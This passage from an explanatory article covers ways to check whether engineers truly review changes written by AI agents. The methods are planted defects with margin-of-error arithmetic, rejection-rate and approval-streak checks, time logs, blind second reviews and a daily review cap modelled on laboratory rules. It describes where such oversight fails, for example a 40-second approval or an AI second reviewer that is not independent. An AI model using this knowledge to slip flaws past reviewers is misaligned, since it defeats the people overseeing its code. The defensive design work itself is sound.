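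The US Transportation Security Administration was already using this system in 2015, when ABC News reported that undercover investigators got mock weapons and explosives past its checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. In one test, an investigator set off an alarm and screeners searched him by hand, but they missed a fake bomb taped to his back. Projected images can't test how well screeners search people by hand. Similarly, an employer that plants only one-line bugs learns little about whether reviewers would notice a flaw in the design of a whole payment system.

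Suppose a company plants 50 realistic defects among the changes an engineer reviews over several months, and she catches 20. Her measured catch rate is 40%. The usual approximate 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50) = 0.136

Her true rate is therefore probably between 26% and 54%. This makes it unlikely that she approves everything or that she catches 80% of such defects. It doesn't show that she is worse than a colleague who caught 26 of 50, because chance could easily account for the difference. With 200 planted defects, the margin of error would shrink to about 7 percentage points.

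The company also needs to know how many sound changes she rejects, because someone who rejected 40% of all changes at random would also catch about 20 of the 50 defective ones. If she rejected only 4% of the sound changes, she must be recognising at least some of the defects.

### Refusals, time and second opinions

Refusal rates are easier to collect but harder to interpret, because the right rate depends on how many changes are bad. Assigning changes at random makes engineers' rates easier to compare. If one engineer then rejects 8% of several hundred changes and another rejects 0.5%, they are almost certainly applying different standards, though the figures don't show whose is better.

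Yu and colleagues suggest checking on reviewers who approve many agent-written changes in a row. For a reviewer who normally rejects 5% of changes, the chance of 100 straight approvals is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so such a streak is worth investigating. For a reviewer who normally rejects 1%, the chance is about 37%, so the same streak is little cause for concern. Yu and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers so that no one reviews too large a share of the agents' code.

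Time logs are better evidence that a review was nominal than that it was substantive. An engineer who approves a 1,000-line change after having it open for 40 seconds can't have read it. Having it open for 40 minutes doesn't show that they did, because they may have been doing something else.

A blind second review can find defects that nobody planted. Suppose Ellen and Kofi review the same 500 changes without seeing each other's comments. Ellen finds 12 serious defects and Kofi finds 10, with six on both lists. Since Ellen caught six of Kofi's 10, her catch rate is roughly 60%. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20 defects, of which they found 16 together. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

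The calculation assumes that a defect Ellen misses is no harder than usual for Kofi to find. Both will probably miss subtle defects, so their combined catch rate is likely to be lower than calculated. Using an AI as the second reviewer would cost less, but its review wouldn't be independent if Ellen had relied on a similar model.

### A legal limit on reviews per day

Limiting how many items each person reviews is the most direct way to protect reading time. American medical laboratories already have such a limit. In 1987, newspapers reported that overworked staff were missing cancers in cervical smears, and Congress then tightened the rules. A technician may now examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and must spread that maximum over at least eight hours, which allows nearly five minutes per slide. The laboratory must also re-examine at least 10% of the slides each technician judged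 normal.

A software company could similarly limit Owen to 24 changes in an eight-hour day, which would give him 20 minutes for each instead of 2.4. The cap wouldn't ensure that he used the time well, so the company would still need planted defects or second reviews. Developers might also combine ten changes into one pull request, so the company would have to limit the number of lines as well. It would also have to decide what to do with the other 176 changes he used to receive each day.
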